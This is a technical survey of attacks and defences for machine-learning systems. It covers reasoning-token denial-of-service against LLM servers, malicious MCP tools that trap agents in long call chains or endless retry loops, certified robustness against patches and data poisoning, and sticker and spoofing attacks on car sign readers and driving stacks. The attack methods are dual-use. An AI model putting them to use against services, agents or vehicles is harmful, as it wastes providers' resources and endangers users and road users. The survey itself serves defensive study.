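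The results ranged from 2,688 tokens for one open model without a reasoning phase to 30,924 for another open model. GPT-5 produced 6,783. Ordinary problems from a mathematics competition led to 11,926 tokens on average, so an attacker with no special tools could get nearly two-thirds of the effect by copying hard questions from the internet. A combination of input and output filters flagged only 1.6% of the trained puzzles.

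The researchers then simulated a server that received 100 requests and allowed replies of up to 32,000 tokens. When 10% of the requests were malicious, those requests took 64.3% of the computing time. If a malicious request costs *k* times as much as a normal one, then

0.1*k* / (0.1*k* + 0.9) = 0.643

which gives *k* ≈ 16. The token counts point to the same ratio. The normal requests were short factual questions, which needed an average of 1,158 tokens across the ten models, and 18,759 is 16 times that.

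The 64.3% figure therefore depends heavily on normal requests being easy. The study also includes everyday questions that need more thought, with answers averaging 4,267 tokens. If normal traffic had resembled these questions, a malicious request would have used only about 4.4 times as much computing capacity as a normal one, and the attacker's share would have been about 33%.

Another result from the same simulation suggests a ratio lower than 16. The server's output of normal answers fell by half, from 8.52 to 4.28 a minute, which would fit a malicious request that takes about nine times as long as a normal one. If malicious requests had taken 64.3% of the server's time, output should have fallen by about that much. With so few requests, chance differences in answer length may explain the gap, but the ratio of 16 is clearly a rough estimate.

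The simulated server also had no continuous batching. Each request occupied all eight GPUs while the others waited, so a long answer delayed every request behind it. The simulation is therefore poor evidence of how long other users of a modern service would wait, though it is reasonable evidence of how much work the puzzles create.

### When long answers delay other users

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested malicious requests that produce long answers on a server with continuous batching. Even when 50% to 75% of requests were malicious, normal users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer.

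A malicious request does little harm here because it holds only one of the *B* places in the batch, while other requests continue to finish and free their places. Wang and colleagues calculate that it adds at most *T*/*B* to another user's average wait, where *T* is the malicious request's prefill time. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer becomes. The calculation assumes that the server has spare memory and is not close to full load.

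Long answers do much more harm once the memory is full, because many servers admit requests strictly in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, everyone behind it waits, including people whose short requests would fit.

Requests already running on the server take up more memory as they generate text. When they no longer fit, the server removes one and often discards its cache, which it later has to rebuild. A few extra tokens from an attacker can be enough to trigger this, and the work of rebuilding grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

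Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps the shared memory nearly full and compared it with three existing attacks meant only to produce long answers. The table shows normal users' average wait for their first token.

| Model | No attack | Existing long-answer attacks | Memory attack, plain prompts | Memory attack, prompts that also prolong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12–1.80 s | 11.05 s | 35.95 s |
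| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13–10.55 s | 97.83 s | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10–13.29 s | 5.31 s | 16.08 s |

The third column shows exceptions to the finding that long answers barely delay anyone. One of the existing attacks made users of the DeepSeek model wait 13 seconds, longer than the memory attack with plain prompts did. On SGLang, a different serving program, existing attacks on the Gemma model caused waits of 175 to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for the memory attack. SGLang sets aside memory in advance for the expected answer, so memory runs out sooner. Continuous batching protects other users only while there is memory left, and an attacker can sometimes use up that memory without any special strategy.

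The study reports the slowdown for the first token as 75 to 742 times compared with normal service in its abstract, and as 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks in its introduction. The detailed results support the abstract's range for the first two models with plain prompts, but the third model slowed by 68 times, and the stronger prompts slowed Gemma by about 800 times. The introduction's range is harder to check because it depends on which existing attack is used for comparison. For Gemma with plain prompts, users waited from 9 to about 750 times as long under the memory attack as under an existing attack. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, cites the maximum of 280. The waits in seconds are a better guide than any of these multiples because the normal wait was so short.

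The test equipment was also small. Most tests used one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters. When the researchers spread a model across all eight GPUs of their server, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. They observed a commercial service running a model with 235 billion parameters to see whether an outsider could estimate how full its memory was, but they did not attack it.

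Each attack in the main comparison cost about a dollar or less at typical token prices. Attacking a large provider would cost correspondingly more because it has far more memory to fill. But normal users fill part of that memory, and the attack cost about 40% less at busy times.

The two studies also measure different kinds of harm. The puzzles mainly raise the provider's bill, a harm security researchers call economic denial of service, and customers may notice nothing. The memory attack makes customers wait. A provider that monitors only response times could miss the puzzle attack for a long time.

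### Agents that keep calling tools

Servers usually limit the length of a single reply, which limits how many tokens one puzzle can make a model generate. An agent can exceed this limit over a whole task because it works in many steps and writes a new reply at each one. If a reply can have at most *M* tokens and the agent takes *n* steps, the task can use up to *n*·*M* tokens.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this through the tools that agents use, such as search or booking services. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which each tool comes with a text description for the agent to read. The attacker runs a tool that works correctly but requires a long series of wordy calls before it returns the result. Because the user gets the right answer, they have little reason to suspect an attack.

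Across six models, the attack increased the number of tokens per task by 66 to 658 times. In the most extreme case, a task that normally took 87 tokens took more than 57,000. Energy use rose by about 100 to 560 times. The agents still completed 76% to 96% of the tasks in the way the attacker intended, and the monitoring systems tested flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

Other users were also affected, as the speed of a normal job on the same server fell by about half. The jobs were probably competing for computing time and memory access. The blocked queue that Wang and colleagues describe is a less likely cause, because the cache was never more than 74% full. Zhou and colleagues ran everything in a simulator with imitation tools, and each task needed only one tool, so real agents may respond differently.

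A simpler attack stops the agent from finishing its task. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes a tool whose instructions contradict each other. The agent follows them, fails, writes new code and fails again in an endless loop. The danger is greater for agents that retry automatically than for those that let a person step in between attempts.

### Limits on length, users and memory

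The simplest defence is a cap on the length of each reply. Liu and colleagues repeated their simulation with lower caps, again with 10% malicious requests. The third column gives *k*, calculated from their results with the earlier formula.

| Longest reply allowed | Computing time taken by malicious requests | Cost of a malicious request compared with a normal one | Fall in normal answers per minute |
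|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 16 times | 49.8% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 12 times | 44.7% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 7 times | 34.1% |
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 3 times | 28.5% |

A low cap also cuts off honest users' answers. The competition problems in the same study needed nearly 12,000 tokens on average, so a cap of 4,000 or 8,000 would ruin many of the answers people use reasoning models for. Setting caps by task would be more sensible, because a service that answers short factual questions loses little from a low cap.

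A token cap can also protect the shared memory. When Wang and colleagues tried their attack on a Llama model limited to 8,192 tokens, normal users waited no longer than usual. This model also tends to end its answers early, so the cap may not be the only reason.

Per-user limits work well only if they count the right thing. *Chatter Attack* (2026) compares several defences in a simulated service, where one measure of server load rose from 2.2 in normal use to 17.4 under attack.

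| Defence | Server load under attack |
|---|---|
| Cap on reply length | 6.2 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 |
| Blocking the attacker's network address | 7.4 |
| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 |
| Limit on each user's rate of requests | 16.4 |
| Blocking addresses when the attacker keeps changing them | 19.3 |

The limit on the number of requests hardly helped, because the attack relies on requests that each use a lot of computing capacity, not on sending many of them. A limit on tokens or memory would address the problem more directly. Wang and colleagues suggest capping each customer's share of the cache so that no single customer can fill the server, but they did not measure how well this works. An attacker could still spread the load over many accounts, so the provider would have to apply the cap to whoever pays for them.

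An agent's budget has to apply to the whole task. Zhou and colleagues tested limits on total tokens and on the number of tool calls. Both capped usage, but the attack still succeeded against most models and used up whatever the limit allowed. The user can therefore lose as much as the budget but no more, which is a good reason to set it close to what the task should need.

Fairer scheduling protects other users without requiring the provider to recognise an attack. *ThinkTrap* (2025) reports that a scheduler that accounts for each request's resource use was highly effective at stopping malicious requests from monopolising the server. However, it also holds back people who legitimately need long answers. Wang and colleagues propose a smaller change that lets short requests overtake a large one that doesn't yet fit in memory. This would remove most of the waiting in the queue, but a steady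 stream of short requests could keep the large one waiting indefinitely. The change also would not help users whose answers have started but are arriving slowly.

Admission control limits how much work enters a computationally intensive stage. Gu and colleagues' survey distinguishes this from limiting the stage's output, which may not save any time. For example, a detector that compares thousands of boxes and then reports only the best 100 still takes the time to compare them all.

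*TrackFlood* tested such a limit between the detector and the tracker, and it largely restored the normal speed. But it also discarded some real objects, which is a serious problem in a car because one of them might be a pedestrian. Keeping the detections with the highest confidence would not reliably solve this, since the attacker can try to give the phantom objects high confidence too.

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks", which introduced the attack, proposed a cut-off based on normal use. The owner measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs need, and the system returns an error when an input goes well beyond that. This suits a translation service or a battery-powered sensor, which can skip an input without much harm. But a car needs an answer for nearly every frame, so its designers have to allow enough time for the worst case and give it a safe way to stop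 when an answer comes too late.

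## What can be proved about resisting an attack

A certificate rules out every attack within its stated limits, which no number of experiments can do. For a classifier *f* and an input *x*, a certificate of radius *r* is a proof that

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* within distance *r* of *x*

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees only that this wrong answer is stable. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose answers are also proved stable.

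When a proof fails, the input may still be safe. A complete method would always find either a proof or a successful attack. But for common neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. Brau and colleagues rule out complete methods for real-time use on networks of any interesting size.

### Defences that failed after publication

A white-box attacker usually relies on the model's gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the output. Some defences disrupt the gradient calculation, for instance by adding randomness. The usual attack then fails, even though the inputs that fool the model still exist.

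*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Attacks adapted to each defence could get round it. Against a defence that uses randomness, for example, an attacker can average the gradient over many runs, much as the designers of the printed turtle averaged over many simulated photographs.

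Researchers later used five warning signs to test for this weakness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the signs do not fit every case, so a defence can pass the test and still have the weakness.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, however large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard version:

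1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower limit *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If *p* is above one half, the safe radius is *R* = *σ*·Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

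The proof works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap, so the winning label can lose only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues showed that in the worst case its share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*.

The distance *d* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. At a distance of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand values by about 8 levels each out of 255.

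More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, and 67% accuracy on clean images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports better results with a generative model that removes most of the noise before classification. The paper also tries choosing the noise level separately for each image.

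| Noise level *σ* | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The 0% is a result of using 10,000 copies. Even if all of them get the same label, *p* can be no higher than about 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 1.6 at this noise level. Choosing the noise for each image did slightly worse than a fixed level of 0.5 at every radius up to 1.5, so on ImageNet it helps only against the largest changes.

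Certificates usually understate a model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that robustness to one fixed attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap is because the robustness figure excludes inputs the model misclassified even without an attack.

The main drawback is the computation required. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. An answer without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but with so few copies the system declined to answer for 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can also change an image so that the vote is nearly tied, which forces the system to decline.

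Newer methods need less computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reports certification nearly ten times faster. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, cut the number of model runs per image from 2,000 to 51 by weakening the guarantee. On average over future inputs, their method approves an answer that an attacker has changed at most 5% of the time. An average guarantee is poorly suited to security because an attacker can choose which road sign to alter and may pick one for which the check fails.

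Another approach needs only one run and no noise. Engineers build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, called its Lipschitz constant. If the top score leads the next by *m*, no change to the input smaller than *m*/(*L*√2) can alter the answer. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, an earlier network of this type had 35.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.14, against 56.1% for smoothing, though the two models had different designs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled the approach to models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1. The approach looks more practical than smoothing for a system with a deadline.

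All of these radii are far too small to cover a sticker. A 20-by-20-pixel patch contains 1,200 colour values, and changing each by half its range moves the image a distance of about 17.

### Masking against patches

Masking methods allow the attacker to change a patch as much as they like but limit its size. The best known is PatchCleanser, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes as the state of the art for classifiers that give each image one label. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German road signs, assuming one square patch that covers 2.4% of the image. It works as follows:

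1. Choose a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For images 128 pixels wide and patches 20 pixels wide, the team used 36 overlapping masks, each 38 pixels wide.
2. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each copy with a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
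4. If no minority label passes this check, return the majority label.

To certify a clean image, the owner classifies it with each mask alone and with each pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the label is correct every time, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer. On an attacked image, one of the masks hides the patch, so the copy with that mask is identical to the clean image with the same mask. It gets the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label must still show part of the patch. Its label becomes correct when the second mask hides the patch, so the wrong label fails step 3.

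With an ordinary classifier, this method certified only 4.8% of the road signs, because a mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the number. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on masked signs, which raised certified accuracy to 60.0%. Accuracy on clean signs was 93.7% with the defence, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary classifier without it. These figures come from 2,000 test images and one training run per model, and the researchers tested only digital patches.

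*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet as 62.1% and its clean accuracy as 83.9%, for a patch that covers 2% of the image.

A car must also handle images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking check cannot certify an image once a patch has fooled the underlying classifier. The defence may still return the right label, but the rest of the car's software has no way to verify that the label is safe. Smoothing avoids this problem because, if the received image has a safe radius of *r*, any clean original within that distance gets the same label.

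Zhou and colleagues combined up to four masks and certified 35.1% of the ImageNet images on which a small patch had fooled the classifier. With a patch covering 2% of the image, they certified 24.8%. But with this larger patch, certified accuracy on clean images was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for an earlier masking method in the same tests. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

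All these figures assume a single patch. The stop sign that a classifier labeled a speed limit sign had several stickers on it, so a one-patch certificate would not have covered that attack.

### Voting against poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses voting to limit the effect of poisoned training data. The method assigns each training sample to one of *k* slices using a number computed from that sample alone, so adding or removing one sample never moves another. It trains a separate model on each slice, and the models vote on every input.

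Suppose 1,000 models classify an image, with 620 votes for "stop" and 280 for the runner-up, "speed limit 50". Each poisoned sample the attacker adds affects only one slice and therefore one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from "stop" to "speed limit 50", cutting the 340-vote lead by two. After 169 poisoned samples, "stop" still leads by at least 451 to 449. With 170, the vote could be tied, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result. Altering an existing sample counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different slices, so the guarantee covers only 84 altered samples.

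The guarantee applies to each input separately, because each is decided by its own vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, provided the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work.

More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each model then learns from less data. The table shows how many poisoned samples the vote could withstand for at least half of the test images.

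| Training data | Attacker's power | Models | Poisoned samples withstood | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | Add or remove samples | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| 50,000 small photographs | Add or remove samples | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| 39,209 road signs | Add or remove samples | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| 39,209 road signs | Add or remove samples | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| 39,209 road signs | Change labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% |

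With 100 models, each is trained on only about nine examples of each type of road sign, which explains the poor accuracy. Results are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels are divided among the models. Training the 50 road-sign models took about 2.2 hours in total on one GPU, but every answer requires running all 50.

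*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from far fewer slices by also calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand. So far this works only for label changes and very wide networks. There may be little room to improve the voting itself. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need as little data as possible to learn the task.

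Voting is hard to apply to pretraining large language models. A vote can withstand at most half as many poisoned samples as there are models, so guaranteeing resistance to the 250 documents that produced gibberish would require at least 500 models, each trained on a small fraction of the text. Fewer models can still help in practice. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker manipulated 10% of the data used to teach a language model people's preferences. For one topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote of 20. Poison spread that widely would probably reach all 20 models, so no certificate would cover this experimental result.

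### Bounds on computing time

A worst-case time bound is a proof that no input can make a program run longer than a stated time. If a car's camera, detector, tracker and braking software run one after another, and their worst-case times add up to less than the deadline, no sponge example can make the car respond too late.

Average speed is a poor guide to how easily a certification method can be scheduled. On small images, an earlier method that adapts the noise level took 20.2 seconds per certificate on average, but up to 42.2 seconds when it needed three rounds. The method by Sun and colleagues took 22.6 seconds, but it is easier to schedule because it does the same amount of work for every image. Both methods are far too slow for driving.

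Masking also has a limit on the number of model runs, but an attacker can push the system towards it. An ordinary image needs 36 runs if the model gives the same answer for every masked copy. A patch that makes the answers differ triggers a second round, for up to 666 runs in total, even if it cannot change the final answer. A car that processes 30 frames a second would then have to complete each run in about 0.05 milliseconds, or do many at once. Designers who planned for only 36 runs would give attackers a new way to delay the car.

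A limit on the number of runs bounds the total time only if each run also has a maximum time. This maximum is hard to establish when other programs compete for the same memory or the chip slows down to avoid overheating. On a shared server with continuous batching, the wait also depends on other users' requests.

### Failures outside the proof

Certificates apply only to the input the model receives, which may not match the actual road. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, or a camera fails and sends a blank image, the model may give a stable, certified answer that the road is clear. An attacker can also exceed the limits assumed in the certificate by using a larger patch, a second patch or one more poisoned sample.

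The proofs also assume that the hardware runs the model correctly. A single flipped bit in a weight can invalidate a previously calculated Lipschitz constant. Smoothing and masking run the same model many times, so a damaged weight can corrupt every vote. Partition voting is less exposed because a fault confined to one model can change only one vote. However, a fault in the program that counts the votes could still change the result.

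Without power there is no answer to certify.

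## Tests on commercial cars and complete driving systems

An attack on a component matters only if it changes what the vehicle does, which also depends on other software, other sensors and often a human driver.

The best evidence about cars on sale comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The researchers tested three published sticker attacks on the sign readers of four recent car models. All three attacks are meant to hide a sign, and one, RP2, is the improved version of the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues.

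The team could not inspect the cars' software, so they used transfer attacks: they designed each set of stickers on one of their own two detectors, then tested it on the cars. One car shows stop signs on its dashboard, two show speed limits and one shows both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, that gave 30 combinations. For each one, the researchers drove past the sign three times on the roof of a car park at 5 mph (8 km/h) and checked whether the dashboard showed it.

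| Attack | Success against other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best laboratory results had no effect on any of the cars, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle. Only two combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

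The average of 6.67% is a reasonable guide to how often an untried sticker would work on a car chosen at random, but a poor guide to the risk for owners of the vulnerable model. The researchers tried six sticker designs on that model's stop-sign recognition, and two worked every time. An attacker could rent the same model, find those two designs in an afternoon and use only those.

Three runs are also too few for a result of "0 of 3" to prove that a car is safe. An attack that worked 63% of the time would still fail in every run of about one in 20 three-run tests. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to read the sign on each approach, and that the daylight would have changed during longer tests.

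### Signs the car has already read

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Their software stores a sign after reading it and deletes it only after the car has passed the sign's location.

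An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could read it. One who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. If *fᵢ* is the chance of success at moment *i*, and the *m* moments are independent, then

chance of hiding a sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *fₘ*)

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 independent moments, the probability that it hides the sign at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If an attack has a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real moments are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

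When the researchers applied a similar formula to outdoor measurements of the three attacks, even white-box versions looked much weaker. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a car with sign memory was 6.6%. RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would detect the sign and store it.

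SIB has one version that hides signs and another that creates false ones. The hiding version looked more effective by the usual frame-by-frame measure, but when sign memory was taken into account, the estimated white-box success rates were 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for creating a false one.

The team did not test false signs on the cars, but Ma and colleagues' posters, which imitate signs, fooled the sign readers of two production cars, as one would expect from the formula.

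Sign memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack and the car that failed has it. The low test speed probably mattered too. A car that can read a sign from 40 metres away has about 18 seconds to read it at 5 mph, but only three at 30 mph. If the car tried to read the sign once per second, and the attack had an independent 90% chance of blocking each try, the sign would stay hidden throughout the approach 15% of the time at 5 mph and 73% at 30 mph. The tests may therefore make these cars look safer than they are on a normal road.

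A carmaker could make false signs harder to create by storing a sign only after two readings in a row, but this would make real signs easier to hide. In the example with 20 moments, the chance of creating a false sign would fall from 88% to 16%, while the chance of hiding a real one would rise from 12% to 84%. Which rule is better depends on whether a missed stop sign or a false one is more dangerous, and that may differ between a car that only displays signs to the driver and one that brakes by itself.

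### From a false echo to hard braking

Sign reading involves one camera, one model and one display, while a self-driving car uses a longer series of steps. Its software detects objects, combines (or "fuses") the results from different sensors, tracks each object over time, predicts where it will go, and plans the car's own path.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, and mapped how an error could pass through the stages of a driving system to a physical result such as braking or a collision. For each error, they asked how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts, how large it is and how close to the car it appears.

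An attacker can, for example, use false LiDAR echoes to create a phantom vehicle ahead of the car. Placing the phantom right in front of the car is the most direct way to cause hard braking, but this usually fails at the first stage because nearby objects return dense, detailed echoes, and attackers struggle to fake objects within 5 metres of a modern sensor.

A more promising attack creates a moving phantom further away and relies on the prediction software to project the phantom's path into the car's.

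| Stage | What stops the attack | What lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Random pulse timing or pulse fingerprinting | A predictable sensor and a phantom at medium range |
| Fusion | The camera shows an empty road, and the software trusts it | The software gives more weight to the LiDAR |
| Tracking | The phantom appears only in scattered frames | It lasts for many frames and moves smoothly |
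| Prediction | The software ignores slow objects or assumes that vehicles keep to their lanes | The predicted path crosses the car's path |
| Planning | The conflict is too distant to need a reaction | The conflict looks close, so the car brakes hard |

Tracking has a similar effect to sign memory, though it typically lasts three seconds at most. It fills in short gaps in detection, which helps an attacker who fakes an object and hinders one who hides a real object.

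An attack's effect also depends on how each product is designed. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, uses its learned prediction model only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. It may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. An attack on that model could therefore seem severe in a laboratory but have no effect on most roads.

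The map by Zhang and colleagues shows which routes are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The team supported three other routes with small experiments on recorded driving data. In one, they made a detector switch a car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the prediction software stopped predicting its path. In another, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the fused system missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Later stages can therefore amplify an error as well as remove it.

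### Fusion as a defence

In the survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 85% of respondents named sensor fusion as a defence against jamming and spoofing. This is a sound idea because the camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the LiDAR data.

There is little direct evidence of how well sensor fusion works against attackers. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four on a system with fusion. Some attacks also defeat fusion. One group designed a physical object that both camera and LiDAR fail to detect. Another altered only the LiDAR data, in a region where the fusion software gave it the most weight. A third sent false satellite positions when the car's other positioning data was weak.

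In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise found that published attacks on complete systems are split fairly evenly between vehicles with one type of sensor and vehicles with several. This shows that combining sensors can fail to stop an attack, but not how often, because researchers tend to publish the attacks that worked.

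Cars may also lack fusion where drivers assume they have it. LiDAR is poor at checking the content of a flat sign, so a map is the natural second source. Wang and colleagues looked up 13 car brands with sign readers, and the websites and manuals for 12 of them mention only cameras.

### Attacks on complete driving systems

Tests of complete systems are rare. The taxonomy narrowed an initial set of 9,748 papers to 21 that attacked a whole vehicle and measured how it behaved. Most of these used simulators, which are cheaper and safer than real cars and let researchers change the surroundings at will.

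*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks that caused more than 70% of objects to be missed or detected wrongly could still leave the complete system's driving unaffected. But it also cites work in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

How long an attack stays in view seems to explain much of the difference. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of a red flower so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. They put the picture on pedestrians' T-shirts in the CARLA driving simulator. On a signpost, it stopped the car just as a real stop sign would.

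The attack failed in all 10 runs when a single pedestrian wore the picture on a T-shirt, partly because a T-shirt is much smaller than a sign. It also failed when two pedestrians stood still, each wearing half of the picture. When the two walked beside the road at about the car's speed, they kept the picture in view and brought the car to a full stop in up to 50% of runs. The attack needs a slow road and careful positioning, so the result is more useful for explaining why other attacks fail than as evidence of a practical threat.

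A complete system is not always more robust than its parts. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) drove a full-size Volkswagen at 20 km/h along a public street while software distorted its camera or LiDAR data. The 72 distortions imitated effects such as snow, glare and sensor noise. None was a deliberate attack, but the experiment is useful because the researchers measured the same distortions on recorded data and on the moving car.

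The recorded data predicted the car's behaviour poorly. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match. None of the five worst distortions on the recordings was among the five worst on the road.

In the LiDAR tests, the software still detected about 96% of the objects it normally found under one kind of random noise, yet the car failed at every strength tested. When the researchers thinned out the LiDAR points instead, the software detected only 74%, but the car completed the route. During some drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared, which probably caused the failures by preventing the planner from producing a stable path. A detection rate averaged over all frames does not reveal this kind of fault.

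An attack's success rate against a model therefore does not prove whether the car is safe. The study covered only one vehicle and one 450-metre street.

### Driving with a single learned model

Zhang and colleagues left out end-to-end driving, in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into steering commands or a planned path. Their map does not apply to such a system, because it has no separate tracker or prediction stage to remove an error. The general lesson about persistence probably still applies, because a car that replans many times a second can recover from a brief mistake.

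Seven of the 21 attacks in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues target end-to-end models. In one, painted lines at a junction made the car turn the wrong way. In another, a backdoor planted in the model during training made the car steer off the road when it passed a billboard showing the trigger.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who drives ahead of the victim's car with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle. A rear camera films how the victim's car responds, and software changes the picture on the screen if the car is not turning enough. The attacker led the car to a chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, while both vehicles obeyed the traffic rules. The method also worked on a small model car.

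The result applies to cars that steer mainly by camera, and the stronger version of the attack requires access to the victim's AI model or a similar one. A separate program that compared the car's position with its planned route should detect the diversion within one or two junctions, unless the attacker also falsified the position.

Other results depend heavily on what counts as success. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on four end-to-end planners, using recorded driving data. On one recording, the attack success rate was 100% for all four, but the collision rate rose only from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the planners and from 8.3% to 25% for a third. These collision rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may represent as few as 12 scenes. The collision rate is the better measure, because a random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner without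 causing any more collisions.

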